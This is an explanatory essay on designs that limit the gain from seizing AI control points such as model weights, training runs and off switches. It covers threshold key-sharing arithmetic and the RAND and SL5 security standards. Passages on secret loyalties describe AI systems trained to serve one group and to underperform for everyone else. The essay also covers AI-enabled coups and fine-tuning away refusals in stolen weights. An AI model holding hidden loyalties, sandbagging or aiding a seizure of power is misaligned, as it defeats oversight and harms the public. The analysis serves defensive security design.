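# Lowering the payoff of seizing any single control point over AI

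## What a control point over AI is, and what seizing one yields

A control point over AI is a key, office, facility or body whose holder can direct, copy, change or stop a powerful AI system. Examples include the password to a company's model files, the chief executive's job and the data centre. A handful of companies build the most capable systems, so there are few such points, and a thief, company leader, official or head of government who seized one might gain a great deal. Most security work tries to prevent seizure. Other designs accept that a seizure may succeed, and limit what any single control point gives its holder. For example, several people each hold part of a key, or several bodies must approve a training run. These designs aim to lower the payoff of seizure, which is what a captor can expect to gain after accounting for the expense, effort and risk of trying.

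### Weights, training and the cost of running a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of each connection. During a training run, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. The first and largest stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to specialise a model or to make it refuse dangerous requests.

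Running a model means loading its weights onto chips and computing an answer. Most customers never have access to the weights and instead send requests to the developer's machines, where the developer can log, filter or refuse them. A thief with a copy of the weights avoids these controls. RAND, an American research institute, describes the result as nearly unrestrained power to abuse the model. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight theft, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that monitoring customers no longer matters once somebody runs the model independently, and that the thief can fine-tune the refusals away. The thief may also need some details of the model's architecture and some engineering skill, but Nevo considers these minor compared with the work of producing the weights.

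The thief still needs computers to run the model, and Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could become the main expense. Newer models often get better answers by computing for longer on each question, and whoever runs the model pays for that. Suppose training budgets stop growing while the computation behind each answer rises a hundredfold. Theft then saves only the price of a training run, which falls every year, and a thief who wants to use the model on a large scale must still pay most of the total cost. A given stock of chips would also handle only one per cent as many tasks at once.

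This is only partly reassuring, because a captor who wants to plan one cyberattack does not need to serve millions of customers. Ord also describes how developers might spend the extra computation during training and then teach a new model to reach the same answers directly. The new model's weights would carry the benefit, so a stolen copy would be worth more.

### The main control points

| Control point | What its holder has | What a captor could do |
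|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The files, and the keys that decrypt them | Copy the model and run it out of the developer's sight |
| Training process | Permission to change the data, the code or the finished weights | Redirect the model for everyone who uses it later |
| Computing hardware | Data centres, chips and their power supply | Monopolise the computing, or stop other people's work |
| Access rights | The accounts and permissions that settle who may use which model | Monopolise the strongest version |
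| Off switch | The means of shutting systems down | Stop systems that others rely on, or keep a dangerous one running |
| Command over deployed systems | Authority to give orders to AI already in service | Redirect drones, robots or office software |
| Company board | Power to appoint and dismiss executives | Redirect the company lawfully, or blind the other directors |
| Public overseers | Powers to inspect, license or prosecute | Blind the public and the other branches of government |

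Unlike everything else in the table, weights can be taken while the original stays in place. The owner may not notice, and nobody can undo the copying. The same goes for algorithmic know-how, to which RAND (2026) has extended its framework for guarding weights. Hardware, by contrast, is bulky and hard to hide. Training works best inside a single data centre, as Ord notes, while a finished model can run across many sites. A captor who occupies one building can therefore halt a training run far more easily than a model already in service.

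Insiders can capture a control point without breaking in. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take over a state. It points out that senior people in an AI company already influence which projects get the chips, and could demand unrestricted, unmonitored use of the best model by arguing that it makes them more productive. Employees would find it hard to stop them.

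Safeguards can be control points too. An off switch for autonomous weapons, which Forethought recommends, also lets its holder disarm whoever depends on those weapons. Similarly, if every widely deployed AI system deferred to one committee on how to interpret the rules it follows, that committee could stage a coup by issuing interpretations. Courts do not have that power today, because people would stop deferring to a court if its judgments became too unreasonable.

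### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

In an April 2025 study, Forethought identified three risk factors. For all three, it assumed AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, which was far beyond the systems of that time.

One control point is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. This can arise openly, without a plot. In one of the study's scenarios, an army under threat from a rival rushes to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has settled which takes priority when the two conflict. In another, a company builds an AI system to work as an engineer, and its managers reject ethical limits on the system as bad for productivity. The system refuses only illegal instructions, so it could comply if told to train the next model to favour the boss, which might not be illegal.

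A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Researchers have built small demonstration models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. Researchers writing in 2025 thought it would be very difficult to plant such a loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed, because doing so took a lot of human technical work. Automated research removes that obstacle, since an executive could have an AI workforce do the tampering. Each generation of systems could then pass the loyalty on to the next. By the time an army inspects a system it is buying, the original tampering may have happened several generations earlier.

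Exclusive access means using AI capabilities that nobody else can match or inspect. The study predicts that access will narrow in two ways. Rising costs, accelerating progress or a government takeover could leave very few developers at the frontier. Within those developers, automation will replace the researchers who now need the best models for their work, and security rules will shut out most other staff. Companies already use new models internally for months before release. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could be enormous.

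These conditions reinforce one another. A chief executive with an openly loyal workforce can use it to plant secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best research tools keeps auditors from finding them. Secretly loyal systems can create exclusive access by helping their principal fully while underperforming for everyone else.

### Why seizing power has taken so many people

Even a dictator depends on many soldiers, clerks and workers, who might refuse orders, work slowly or reveal secrets. Most large undertakings have depended on many people in the same way. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate.

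Some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. Davidson explains how in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. No soldier wants to fight comrades and lose, so most join whichever side they expect the others to join. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce a believable victory can therefore win soldiers over even if most preferred the old government. They still need the rest of the country to cooperate afterwards. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that met such widespread discontent that it eventually handed power back to a more democratic government.

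With sufficiently capable AI, a plotter would need fewer recruits before a coup and less cooperation after it, because machines could replace the people who refuse. Davidson thinks it would be enough for a tenth of an army's AI systems to be secretly loyal to the plotter, if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

People disagree about how likely this is, and capturing one institution falls short of capturing everything. 80,000 Hours observes that no single institution today, not even the world's most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

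### Luttwak's political centre

That observation has a long history in the study of coups. Luttwak's *Coup d'État* (2016), the revised edition of a 1968 handbook, explains how to overthrow a government by infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest. The plotters' power therefore comes from the state itself. Luttwak's third precondition for a coup begins, "The target state must have a political center." There can be several centres, provided the plotters can identify them and they are political bodies rather than, say, hereditary ones. But power may lie in places "too difficult or too numerous to seize".

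His first example is the United States in 1800, when the federal government was little more than an agency of the states and a coup in Washington "would have seized very little". By 1900 a coup there could have given plotters considerable control over much of the country. In the Congo of the early 1960s, a successful coup in the capital would have won a very small fraction of the territory, and plotters would have needed separate coups in several provincial cities. Nigeria's plotters of January 1966 faced two centres of power, the federal capital and the seat of the northern ruler who dominated the federation. They killed both leaders, but the effort overstretched them, and the army's senior officer took power.

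Luttwak was telling attackers which targets to avoid. Applying the passage to the design of constitutions or AI systems goes beyond his argument, and his own cases suggest the drawbacks this might have. The Congolese capital was of little value to attackers because the government there could barely govern. In Nigeria, the second centre defeated the plotters but did not save civilian rule. He also thinks federal systems are unstable, always either centralising or breaking up, so a designed division of power will probably need ongoing maintenance.

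According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh rejects treating coups as battles, an approach the reviewer associates most with Luttwak. If a coup's outcome depends on who people think is winning, a place with little real power may still be worth taking, provided everyone treats its holder as the victor. This seems right about human soldiers, but a machine that obeys anyone with valid credentials will do so regardless of who seems to be winning. For machines, Luttwak's question about what the captured place actually controls therefore seems more useful.

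### Harder to take, worth less, easier to undo

In *Coup d’État*, Luttwak sees nothing to prevent a coup in the United Kingdom, which has a political centre to seize. But the plotters would probably not last, because officials and the public understand where lawful authority comes from and would act to restore it. That makes London fairly safe for a different reason than Washington in 1800, where there was little to seize. Locks, guards and background checks offer a third kind of protection by making the seizure itself harder.

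Which of these remedies is available depends on the control point. Nobody can recall a copied file, so defenders of model weights can only prevent theft or make a stolen copy less useful. Tampering with a model is easier to reverse. Forethought suggests computing a digital fingerprint of the weights straight after training and storing it in several safe places. A later mismatch would reveal the change, and a developer with a clean copy could restore it. A political seizure can be reversed only if someone outside the captor's control still has the strength to act, which would be doubtful if the army and civil service were automated.

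It also matters who seizes the control point. Stronger security does little against a chief executive who already has access. Reducing what a control point yields works against both insiders and outsiders. For example, several companies could supply an army's AI, so that corrupting one supplier is not enough to control it. Even then, Forethought warns, if the suppliers all build their products with one laboratory's AI, they could all pass on that laboratory's tampering.

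LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* explains that political scientists distinguish the disposition to seize power from the opportunity to do so. The remedies here all work on opportunity. They may also affect disposition, because many leaders might try only if they had an easy chance. One objection is that a determined leader would dismantle the safeguards first, and Forethought accepts that this could happen to many of them. It replies that a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and that powerful people who would lose influence have reason to resist. This reply is more convincing for a chief executive, who faces courts and regulators, than for a head of government who already controls both.

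## The arithmetic of requiring several people to agree

Suppose that a would-be captor weighs an attempt on a control point as a gamble. On average, the attempt pays when

P × V > C + (1 − P) × L

P is the chance of success, V is the value of what the captor would seize, C is the cost of trying, and L is the loss on failure, such as a job or years in prison. The captor bears C whether the attempt succeeds or fails. Economists have long analysed crime in this way. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people offend when they expect more from the offence than from spending their time and resources on something else.

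Suppose a key has a single holder, whom the captor has a 10% chance of capturing by theft, bribery or threats. Let V be 1,000, C be 10 and L be 50, in any unit. The captor can expect to gain 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 and lose 10 + 0.90 × 50 = 55, for an average profit of 45. Safeguards can change any of the four terms, and the last column of this table shows how far each would have to change, on its own, to make the attempt unprofitable.

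| Term | Safeguards that change it | Where the attempt stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| P | Splitting the key among several holders, better locks | Below about 0.057 |
| V | Several suppliers, shared access, ways to undo a seizure | Below 550 |
| C | Anything that makes an attempt slower or more expensive | Above 55 |
| L | Detection, dismissal, prosecution | Above 100 |

The penalty for failure would have to double, while the chance of failure would only have to rise from 90% to about 94%. This is partly because a failed captor also forfeits the prize, whereas Becker's convicted offenders pay their penalty out of the proceeds. Becker notes that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, and shows that this holds if offenders like taking risks. People who try to seize power may well like taking risks. Some also have little to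 lose, such as a president who already expects to go to prison after leaving office.

### Capturing enough of the holders

In a threshold scheme, or k-of-n, any k of n holders can act together and fewer than k cannot. If the captor has the same chance q of capturing each holder, and each capture is independent of the others, then the chance of capturing at least k is

P = Σ (from j = k to n) [n! / (j! (n − j)!)] × qʲ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ

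Each term of the sum is the chance of capturing exactly j holders. For 3-of-5 with q = 0.10, the chances of capturing exactly three, four and five are 0.0081, 0.00045 and 0.00001, so P is about 0.0086. The captor can now expect to gain 8.6 and lose 59.6, so the attempt is no longer worthwhile. Even a captor with nothing to lose (L = 0) would spend 10 for an expected gain of 8.6.

The example holds C fixed at 10 for simplicity. In practice, C would be higher for five people than for one, which would discourage the captor further. But V may be far more than 1,000. At about 7,000, an attempt on the 3-of-5 scheme becomes worthwhile again, so an arrangement that protects a company's bank account might not protect something worth as much as control of a government.

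Splitting a key can also make it less secure. If any one of the five holders can act alone, the captor needs only one of them, and P rises to 0.41. *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report by the US standards agency NIST, points out that more shares give an attacker more places to attack, so a scheme with a low threshold can be easier to defeat than an ordinary key.

### Lockout and blocking

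Lockout occurs when the legitimate owners cannot act because too few holders are available or willing. Suppose each of the five holders is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others, because of illness, travel or a lost share. The 3-of-5 scheme locks its owners out when at least three holders are unavailable, which has a probability of about 0.0012.

| Arrangement | Chance of capturing enough holders | Captor's average profit | Chance of lockout | Holders who can block |
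|---|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.10 | 45 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1-of-5 | 0.41 | 370 | 0.0000003 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 0.081 | 26 | 0.00003 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | −51 | 0.0012 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.00046 | −60 | 0.023 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | −60 | 0.23 | 1 |

Requiring three of five holders to agree (3-of-5) makes control harder to capture than it is with a single holder, and also makes the owners less likely to be locked out. With 2-of-5, the owners are almost never locked out, but capture is still worth attempting. With 5-of-5, capture is nearly impossible, but the owners would be unable to act almost a quarter of the time.

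The last column matters when the captor wants to stop something. If n − k + 1 holders refuse, only k − 1 remain, one short of the threshold. Under 5-of-5, a single holder can therefore block any action, and the captor has a 41% chance of capturing at least one. With C and L unchanged, obstruction is worth attempting once its value to the captor reaches about 97, less than a tenth of the value of the original prize. A high threshold therefore makes the power to act hard to seize but the power to block easy to seize. With an odd number of holders, a bare majority such as 3-of-5 makes the two equally difficult.

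Bitcoin owners face a version of this choice, because their funds can require several digital signatures and some owners lose their keys. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, look for the threshold that minimises the owner's expected loss from theft and lockout together. They write the threshold as a fraction, τ = k/n. In their main model, the owner's chance of having enough keys is 1 − (a/2)τ² and the thief's is 1 − (b/2)τ², so a and b measure how quickly each chance falls as the threshold rises. The best threshold is then

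τ* = √((b − a) / (ab))

For a = 1 and b = 2.5, this comes to about 0.77, close to 4-of-5. They conclude that an owner who makes the keys easier to keep, for instance by engraving them on fireproof metal, should raise the threshold. That fits the binomial arithmetic. If each holder were unavailable only 1% of the time, a 4-of-5 rule would lock its owners out about as rarely as a 3-of-5 rule does at 5%.

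They also conclude that better security against thieves should raise the threshold, which they admit is counterintuitive. This seems to depend on their modeling better security as a steeper fall in the thief's chances with each step up in the threshold. In the binomial example, better security allows a lower threshold. If the chance of capturing each holder fell from 10% to 2%, P for 2-of-5 would be about 0.004, which is low enough to deter the captor.

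The model also gives theft and lockout the same cost, the value of the coins. Someone guarding a powerful AI system might consider a hostile takeover far worse than a week's delay, and would then want a higher threshold than a bitcoin owner with the same keys.

Ray and Saraswathi treat schemes with the same fraction, such as 2-of-3 and 4-of-6, as equivalent, and leave the differences to later research. The differences are large when holders are independent. A captor's chance of success is 0.028 under 2-of-3 but only 0.0013 under 4-of-6, which also locks its owners out less often. Moore and Shannon proved that enough unreliable components in the right structure can make a completely reliable system. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, observes that this takes an infinite number of components and therefore, to an economist, an infinite cost. A company would run out of trustworthy,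 independent holders long before reaching complete reliability.

### Honest mistakes

People who hold a key or a vote also make honest errors of judgement, and the number who must agree affects which errors get through. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985 working paper; published in the *American Economic Review*, 1986) compares two organisations with two screeners each. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if either screener approves it. In a hierarchy, both must approve. If each screener approves a project with probability s, the polyarchy accepts it with probability s + (1 − s)s and the hierarchy with probability s².

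Suppose each screener approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The polyarchy then accepts 96% of the good projects and 36% of the bad, while the hierarchy accepts 64% of the good and 4% of the bad. Whatever the figures, if the screeners are equally strict in both organisations, the polyarchy accepts more bad projects and the hierarchy rejects more good ones.

The two organisations treat a project differently only when the screeners disagree about it, so the choice between them depends on whether projects with mixed reviews are worth having on average. With the figures above, and with good and bad projects equally common and equally important, the two do equally well. If a bad project does ten times as much harm as a good project does good, the hierarchy is much better. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable system seems to fit this second case, which favours requiring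 several approvals, although the owners would then lose over a third of the good runs.

This assumes that screeners are equally careful under both rules, and Sah and Stiglitz argue that they would not be. In a hierarchy, each screener knows that somebody else is checking and can be less strict. In a polyarchy, screeners are stricter because nobody will recheck an approval and because the other screener has already rejected some of the projects they see. If joint responsibility made each of two approvers accept 40% of bad projects instead of 20%, the pair would accept 16%, hardly better than the 20% accepted by one careful person. With fixed standards, a poorer mix of projects favors the hierarchy, but in one of their worked examples where screeners adjust, the polyarchy does better whenever fewer than half the projects are good.

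They also show that every approval rule has an equivalent veto rule, apart from the effort of keeping everyone informed. Letting either of two people veto a project has the same effect as requiring both to approve it. An off switch that any one holder can use therefore requires unanimity to keep the system running and, like any unanimity rule, makes obstruction easy. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extends the analysis to committees, where the designer chooses how many members to have and how many must agree, and weighs fewer errors against the cost of more reviews.

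### When one event captures everyone

So far each capture has been independent of the others. A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. For example, five holders might keep their shares on the same brand of device or owe their jobs to the same chief executive.

Add to the 3-of-5 scheme a 10% chance that a single event captures everyone. The captor succeeds if that event happens, or if it does not and the ordinary attempt works anyway:

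P = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.108

The captor can now expect to gain about 108 and lose about 55, so the attempt is worthwhile again. Raising the threshold barely helps, because even 5-of-5 leaves P at just over 0.10. Splitting control still helps somewhat, since a single holder exposed to the same event would fall with probability 0.19. But in this example, a common-cause probability of only 4.9% is enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

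The nuclear industry has measured how often backup equipment fails together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the estimates that US regulators use, which give the share of failure events that disable more than one component. For pairs of one category of motor-driven pump, about 1.1% of failure events disable both. The figure is higher for some causes: 1.5% for design faults, 1.9% for human error and 3.5% for environmental conditions such as fire or debris. Recorded common-cause events of all kinds fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

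If key holders were as independent as these pumps, the 3-of-5 scheme would hold up well. As a rough translation, if the common-cause chance were one hundredth of the 10% individual risk, P would stay below 0.01. But nobody is trying to break the pumps. A captor would look for whatever the holders have in common and attack that, so the pump figures are probably far too optimistic for people guarding something valuable. The attempt may not even require a crime, because a head of government who can lawfully replace all five holders could defeat the scheme with a single order.

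### Approaching the holders one at a time

A captor who bribes or threatens people can approach them one at a time, and the odds then depend heavily on what a holder does after refusing. If refusals stay secret, the captor can try all five holders, and P is 0.0086 as before. If the first refusal sets off an alarm that ends the plot, the captor needs three successes in a row, and P falls to 0.10³ = 0.001. If refusals stay secret and the captor can keep coming back, P rises over time. With one attempt a year on each holder not yet captured, it reaches about 0.33 after five years.

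Bribery could be easier than these figures imply, because the attempts influence one another. Under 3-of-5, a holder who believes that three colleagues will sell would lose the bribe by refusing and still not stop the plot, so a captor who can create that belief may buy shares cheaply. Soldiers face a similar choice in Singh's account of coups. Under 5-of-5, each holder knows that refusing would defeat the plot, so each can demand a much higher price.

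Holders can protect against stolen or copied shares by periodically computing new shares of the same secret and discarding the old ones. NIST describes this as reducing the number of compromised shares to zero. An attacker must then collect enough shares between one refresh and the next. With yearly refreshes, the five-year chance of 0.33 falls to about 0.04.

Ray and Saraswathi consider changing the threshold over time instead. In their example, a company's three top executives hold a 2-of-3 scheme that drops to 1-of-3 after a year, in case two of them lose their keys, and after five years lets the chairman act alone. In their model, it makes sense to lower the threshold over time if the thief's access fades or grows only slowly, but the threshold should rise if the thief gains access faster than the owner loses it. A fixed timetable like the company's would be dangerous against a patient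 captor, who could wait until one holder is enough.

Neither remedy does much about a holder who has taken a bribe and kept the job, because that person receives a new share along with everyone else. Replacing the holders periodically would help, provided the captor does not choose the replacements.

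## Splitting the keys to model weights

A leading model's weights can fill more than a terabyte. A developer can encrypt them, which scrambles them so that only someone with the key can read them. The key is typically a random number 256 binary digits long, which nobody could guess. The developer then has to guard one number instead of a terabyte of data. A threshold scheme can divide that number among several holders.

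Large systems often use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The owner can then split or replace the master key without re-encrypting the weights.

### Shamir's secret sharing

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better way to split a key than cutting it into pieces. If a key is cut into pieces, losing any piece destroys the key, and each piece a thief steals makes the rest easier to guess. Shamir's method relies on the fact that two points are needed to determine a straight line.

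Suppose the secret is 7, and we want any two of three people to be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. A dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line 7 + 3x. The line's value at x = 0 is the secret, and each person receives its value at a different nonzero x.

| Holder | x | 7 + 3x | Share (modulo 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
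| First | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two holders can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0:

- First and second: the slope is 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 gives 7.
- Second and third: the slope is 5 − 2 = 3. Two steps back from 2 give −4, which equals 7.
- First and third: over two steps the line changes by 5 − 10 = −5, which equals 6, so the slope is 3. One step back from 10 gives 7.

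A single holder learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. The first holder knows one point on the line, but each of the eleven possible secrets fits that point with exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random. For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves. Real keys need a prime number far larger than 11.

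Holders can cheat. If the second holder submits 3 instead of 2, the first two holders will compute 6, and no one can tell from the numbers alone who lied. Extended versions of the scheme let holders check one another's shares. A more serious problem is that the dealer has the whole key at the start, and the machine that recombines the shares has it later. Anyone who controls either of them at that moment can take the key without a quorum.

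### Decrypting without rebuilding the key

Threshold decryption avoids this problem because nobody reassembles the key. Each holder uses their share to do part of the decryption, and anyone can combine the partial results. The same three shares can illustrate this with ElGamal, a public-key encryption method from the 1980s. The calculation is now modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents follow the same modulo-11 arithmetic as the shares.

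1. The secret key is still 7. The public key is 2⁷, which equals 13 modulo 23.
2. To encrypt the number 4, a sender picks a random exponent, say 3, and computes 2³ = 8 and 13³ = 12. The sender transmits the 8, along with 4 × 12, which equals 2. The 12 stays hidden.
3. Someone with the whole key could recover the 12 as 8⁷. Instead, the first holder uses the share 10 to compute 8¹⁰ = 3, and the second uses the share 2 to compute 8² = 18.
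4. Anyone can now compute 3² ÷ 18 = 12, and then 2 ÷ 12 = 4, which is the original number.

Nobody has computed the 7, and the holders can use their shares again. They can also create the shares jointly, so no dealer ever knows the key.

With two layers of keys, however, the holders decrypt the data key, which opens the weights. Threshold decryption prevents anyone from holding the complete master key, but the machine at the end of the process still receives the complete data key.

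### From quorum to running model

Each holder can keep a share in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a key internally without releasing it. To deploy a model, an operator sends the holders a request that identifies the copy, the machine and the purpose. Each holder who agrees unlocks their module, which does its part of the decryption. Once enough holders have agreed, the data key must reach a machine they trust to use it properly.

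That machine can contain an enclave, or trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a chip that the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip must first prove what software it is running (attestation). It computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, the server sends the data key in a form that only this enclave can open. RAND (2024) recommended that such an enclave run only audited, signed code, which outputs the model's answers and never the weights. When the job ends, the chip erases the key and the decrypted weights from its memory. A log that nobody can edit records who approved what.

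The available hardware falls short of this. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, point out that memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the computer's main processor, and that commercial designs do not claim to withstand physical attack. They also warn that an attacker might combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would release alone. Jang, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, notes that Google's AI chips did not yet support this kind of protection. Developers use many kinds of chip, and weights that run on several kinds are only as secure as they are on the least secure one.

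Attestation also creates new control points. The chip's other protections all depend on its firmware, or built-in software, and the manufacturer holds the key that signs that firmware. Someone has to maintain the list of approved programs. A captor who could add a program to that list might leave the key holders alone and wait for them to approve a routine request.

### Running copies

A chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so splitting the key protects stored copies much better than running ones. Someone who steals a backup disk gets nothing useful, but an administrator of the running system may not need a key, because the key holders have already approved the decryption. The administrator might copy the weights from memory or give the model instructions. A good enclave prevents the copying, but it doesn't stop the administrator from instructing the model, and an insider trying to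 seize control may only want to use the model where it is.

A service that runs on thousands of machines has to restart some of them at all hours, and nobody will want to get three people's approval each time. The holders would probably approve a whole group of machines for days or weeks, and during that period the server that hands out keys becomes the control point. A quorum is more practical for rare events, such as setting up a copy at a new site. RAND recommended that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each authorised copy of the full weights.

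Some researchers would instead divide the weights themselves among machines, so that no participant ever has the whole model.

Limits on outgoing data can protect running copies no matter who holds the key. Answers to users are tiny compared with the weights, so a developer can restrict outgoing data, for example with cables of limited capacity, and still serve customers. RAND suggested a total limit of about 5% of the weights' size per year. At that rate, sending out a full copy would take 20 years. But a thief could shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, and part of a model may be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advised developers to assume that the useful portion is no more than a tenth of the full size, which would reduce the 20 years to two.

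The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful with almost no downside, while others thought they would fail and severely disrupt legitimate work. The limits would not stop someone from carrying out a disk, which guards and searches would have to prevent.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study also proposed five security levels, which AI companies and policy researchers have since adopted as a common scale.

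| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of its measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypt the weights and log who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Keep the weights on servers and the keys in a management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Let no more than 20 people make copies, and require two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
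| SL4 | Leading state agencies in most of their operations | Use enclaves, and limit outgoing data in hardware |
| SL5 | The same agencies in their top-priority operations | Isolate the network completely, and let nobody work on the system alone |

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and expected companies to need help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels. On the highest two, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would be enough against anyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

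### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach the top level by 2028 or 2029. It works with engineers from those companies and with government security specialists. Version 0.1 of its standard, a draft from March 2026, focuses on measures that take years to prepare. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion.

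The draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, and at least one must belong to the most heavily vetted group of staff. A company may enforce this with split keys or with an approval workflow. An administrator who can alter the workflow software may be able to remove the second approver, whereas nobody can recover a key split with Shamir's scheme from only one of the two required shares. The draft also lets each company decide which operations need two approvals, and both approvers can be its employees.

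Staff fall into five tiers according to their access. Only the top tier may enter secure areas without an escort, and even they must work in pairs. The company screens them again every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough against hostile states, and ask whether governments will have to help.

The weights stay in "weight enclaves", meaning isolated sections of a network, not areas of a chip. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only tested and signed code, and has a physical limit on outgoing data. Enclaves are not allowed to connect directly to each other, so large transfers must go on encrypted disks or similar media. This could make training one model across several sites infeasible, and the draft includes a request for suggestions.

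All traffic between two sites on the wider secure network must pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product would not expose the data. This addresses one common-cause failure, but for most other components the draft calls for different suppliers only where feasible.

Several questions remain open, including the exact limit on outgoing data and whether chips with the necessary protections will arrive in time. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this means much without government accreditation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* forecasts that, on the default path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

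Official US standards are also at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is an initial public draft from July 2026. At a NIST (2026) workshop that month, speakers presented the SL5 proposal and a RAND standard for SL3.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic has published the most detail about who can reach its weights. Its early statement *Frontier Model Security* describes a system in which nobody has permanent access to critical machines, and employees must ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company introduced two-party authorisation for access to the weights and preliminary limits on outgoing data, according to *Activating ASL-3 Protections*.

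In the same month, Anthropic narrowed its promise by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the scope of that security standard, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The standard still covered corporate espionage teams, and the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. All three provide Anthropic with computing, as Jang notes, so some of their employees may administer machines that run its models.

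Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) recommends that, once AI can automate research, all developers in the industry should be able to argue strongly that even malicious insiders with the highest access could not use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably mean restricting everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not commit to following the recommendation unilaterally, but it plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders.

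Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the other two leading American developers promised less in 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may nonetheless require two people to approve access to weights, without having promised to.

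### Who should hold the shares

Giving every share of the key to a company's own staff protects the weights against thieves and any one dishonest employee, but not against the chief executive, who can replace the holders. The protection depends on how many shares each powerful person or body can control. Under 3-of-5, three shares are enough either to decrypt the weights or to block decryption, so nobody should control more than two.

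The table shows how many shares a chief executive and a home government could command, under the pessimistic assumption that a government can coerce anyone on its territory.

| Holders in a 3-of-5 scheme | Chief executive | Home government |
|---|---|---|
| Five employees | 5 | 5 |
| Three employees, an auditor, the government | 3 | 5 |
| Two employees, an independent director, an auditor, the government | 2 | 5 |
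| Two employees, an auditor, two foreign allies with one share each | 2 | 3 |
| One employee, an auditor, one ally with two shares, another ally with one | 1 | 2 |

Only the last arrangement keeps both below three. These counts may be optimistic, because the company pays its auditor and the chief executive may have chosen the "independent" director. Outside holders must also understand what they are approving, and an auditor who receives many routine requests may stop reading them.

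It takes at least three independent governments to ensure that none can decrypt the weights or block decryption alone. If two governments divide the five shares, one of them will have at least three and can decrypt alone. If they hold three shares each under a 4-of-6 rule, neither can decrypt alone, but either can block decryption. A state that depends on a model for its defence would probably be reluctant to accept a three-government arrangement, since two allies acting together could deny it access. Foreign shares also protect only the stored copies, so a government can still take over the running ones by sending soldiers to the data centre.

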